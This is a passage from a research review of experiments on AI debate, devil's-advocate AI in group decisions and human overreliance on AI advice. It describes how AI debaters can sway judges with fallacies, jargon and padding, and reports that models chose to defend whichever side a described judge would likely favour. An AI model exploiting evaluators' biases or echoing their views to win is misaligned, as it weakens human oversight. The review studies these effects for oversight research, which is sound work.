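The 192 participants each answered four questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine, and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They could question GPT-3.5, an AI system they knew was usually but not always right. Its own answers to three of the four questions were correct. Before questioning it, half of the participants read an argument it had written for each possible answer.

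People who read both arguments finished with 73% correct, compared with 69% for the others, but this difference could be due to chance. Neither group beat the 75% they would have scored by always accepting the AI's answer. On the questions the AI got wrong, people who read both arguments were more accurate, but the researchers had not planned that comparison.

Both groups moved towards the AI's answer, but people who had read both arguments moved less. Their average change was equivalent to going from 50% to about 74% confidence in that answer, compared with 83% for the others. Recchia and colleagues had expected the arguments to make people better at following the AI only when it was right, but they found no clear sign of this in their main test. People who had read both arguments also had worse Brier scores (0.376 against 0.329). The opposing case may have worked much like calibration feedback,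 by making people more hesitant in general.

Showing people more of an AI system's output does not alone prevent overreliance. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI system had low confidence. Top-2 assistance, which showed people the model's answers, raised their accuracy on the 46 questions the model got right but made no meaningful difference on the 76 it got wrong. People did not show the same overreliance when they answered smaller parts of a question without seeing the model's answers. Dividing questions this way may be a useful alternative to debate for arguments that split neatly into steps.

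### Can debaters exploit the judge's biases?

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, October 2026) is the main evidence against debate. Its experiment had 369 participants, recruited online from 35 countries. Each read a debate about one of four detective stories, such as one about a stolen necklace, without seeing the story itself. One AI debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Participants earned a 50-cent bonus for choosing the real culprit.

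In most of the debates, one side had a rhetorical advantage. Its arguments kept returning to its own opening account, contained logical fallacies, used technical jargon, or were longer than necessary. The researchers gave these advantages to the truthful side as often as to the other. On average, an advantage shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that had it (plausible range 2.9 to 14.2). The four methods had similar effects, but the experiment was too small to confirm the effect of any one method.

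People chose the right suspect about 52% of the time overall and about 51% of the time in the debates without rhetoric, so rhetoric cannot be the main reason for their errors. The debates apparently did little to help people find the truth, even when both sides argued plainly.

The experiment also left out the defence that debate is supposed to provide, because Liu and colleagues rewrote one side's arguments without updating the other side's replies. The opponent therefore had no chance to point out the fallacy or explain the jargon. They also kept only the rewritten debates that had moved at least one of six AI judges in the intended direction and none the other way. The result shows that judges can miss rhetorical tricks when nobody points them out, but not how well the tricks would work against an opponent who could respond.

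People who correctly named the side with the rhetorical advantage had chosen it less often than the rest (48% against 63%), but they were no more accurate than the others. Recognising the trick may have helped them resist it. However, they answered that question after giving their verdict, so some may have called a side biased because they had rejected it.

Neither confidence nor expertise protected people from error. People who rated their confidence 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time. People very familiar with detective stories were right 42% of the time, compared with 58% for those unfamiliar with them. Confidence was more informative in the debates run by Carro and colleagues (2026), where people who were at least 85% confident were right 75% of the time, but they were still overconfident by at least 10 percentage points.

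Liu and colleagues suggest directing judges' attention to physical evidence, such as marks left at the scene, after noticing that people who cited it to explain their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for people who gave other reasons. However, people rarely cited physical evidence in the two hardest stories, so much of the difference may come from the stories. In the necklace story, people who cited it did better than those who didn't (85% correct against 25%), but in the easiest story they did worse (63% against 76%). People who cited physical evidence also chose the side with the rhetorical advantage 69% of the time.

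The order of speaking may also matter. People were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But the truthful side always spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, so the experiment can't separate the effect of order from the effect of the story.

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2025) found the opposite order effect with an AI judge. Four AI models debated 145 questions with no agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas. When one model could read the other's latest argument before replying, the judge strongly favoured the one that spoke second. In later debates, much the same team avoided this by having both sides write at the same time and swapping the order in which judges read their arguments.

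The 2025 study also let models choose which side to defend. When the researchers described a judge whose values conflicted with a model's usual answer, the model often switched to the side the judge would probably favour. A debater that can choose its side might reinforce what an evaluator already believes, so assigning sides seems safer.

Models won debates more often when they defended the answer they had usually given beforehand. Carro and colleagues (2025) see this as support for the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. That interpretation goes too far, because arguing against one's usual answer to a moral dilemma is not the same as defending a false claim. Another AI judge also rated the models' arguments as clearer and more relevant when they argued against their usual answers, which is evidence against the idea.

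### AI devil's advocates in groups

Organisations have long assigned someone to argue against the prevailing view, but *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) cites evidence that people who have to argue for something they don't believe tend to produce weak or superficial objections. A junior employee may also hesitate to challenge a powerful colleague because it could hurt their career, a risk an AI system doesn't face.

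Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, tested an AI facilitator with 138 groups of three. Each group had to choose the best of three job candidates by text chat. Every member had information the others lacked, and what each member knew at the start pointed to a different candidate, so the group could find the best one only by sharing information. The facilitator had no access to the candidates' ratings. It summarised the discussion, encouraged quiet members to contribute, and argued for an alternative when the group seemed to be agreeing too soon.

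All three members chose the best candidate in 56.5% of groups with the facilitator and 32.6% of groups without it. This is a large gain from a system that had not been given the answer. But Córdova and colleagues did not test the devil's advocate separately from the summaries and the encouragement, which could have produced most of the benefit. Groups with the facilitator were also much more likely to vote unanimously. Since a group counted as correct only if all its members agreed, some of the gain may have come from helping people agree.

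Other experiments measured how people felt about the discussion rather than whether they were right. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, studied 24 groups of three senior members and one junior member. AI counterarguments made the atmosphere more flexible and the decision process more satisfying. When the AI also presented the junior member's objections as its own, junior members took part more but felt less safe. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), junior members felt less isolated when an AI disagreed with the majority, but some doubted that the AI's disagreement changed the decision enough to justify the extra effort.

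A dissenting AI can also weaken the pressure to agree with other AI systems. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) found that people followed a panel of AI advisers most when it was unanimous, and that a single dissenter partly relieved this pressure. Organisations that ask several AI systems to check an argument should therefore probably show reviewers any disagreement, not only the majority verdict.

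### Do the studies really disagree?

The experiments differ so much that their results are compatible. The table lists those that involved opposing AI arguments.

| Study | Judges | Advantage of the AI debaters over the judge | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | People with strong views on COVID-19 | Articles the judges could not open | 63.2% before debate, 70.1% after |
| Recchia and colleagues | Members of the public | Better knowledge of law, medicine and Lojban | 73% with both arguments, 69% without |
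| Carro and colleagues (2026) | Non-experts | More general knowledge | 41.3% before debate, 57.6% after |
| Liu and colleagues | Members of the public | The full detective story | About 52% after debate |
| Carro and colleagues (2025) | An AI model | Small | No correct answers to measure |

Only the studies by Rahman and by Carro in 2026 measured people's accuracy before and after a debate. Liu and colleagues tested whether style influences judges. They did not ask for a verdict beforehand or test anyone without a debate, so their result cannot show whether debate helped or harmed accuracy. Style plausibly influences judges in the other debates too, but a debate can improve judgments on average even if it rewards the better speaker.

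The benefit of debate also depends on how much more the debaters know than the judge. In the earlier research that Carro and colleagues (2026) review, debate beat a single adviser when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. Rahman and colleagues mention one such experiment in which non-experts reached 88% accuracy. Without this advantage, debate did not consistently beat judges who answered alone, and one study found that it helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling which answer was right. But the gap can also become too large. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites work on four oversight games in which debate had the highest success rate at a fixed gap in ability, but every method became less successful as the supervised system grew stronger.

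Results from AI judges may not apply to people. In the 2026 experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate improved GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but did not reliably help most of the other AI judges. In panels of copies of one model, a lone judge with the right answer abandoned it in 26% of cases, while a lone judge with a wrong answer corrected it in 18%. In panels of different models, lone judges corrected wrong answers more often than they abandoned right ones, which is another reason to use a critic from a different model family.

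None of the human judges were experts in the subject they judged. Experts might gain more from a debate because they are better able to check a flaw once someone points it out. But they might gain less if they already know the main objections, like the lawyers who listed reasons they might lose a case but were no better calibrated.

None of the studies gave judges calibration training or taught them to consider the opposite before they read the opposing case. Liu and colleagues included one short practice debate with feedback, and Rahman and colleagues gave judges guidelines. Recchia and colleagues gave everyone a tutorial that took a median of 18 minutes and included advice on how to question the AI. Since every judge in each study received the same preparation, these experiments can't show whether it helped, or whether trained judges would be harder to mislead.
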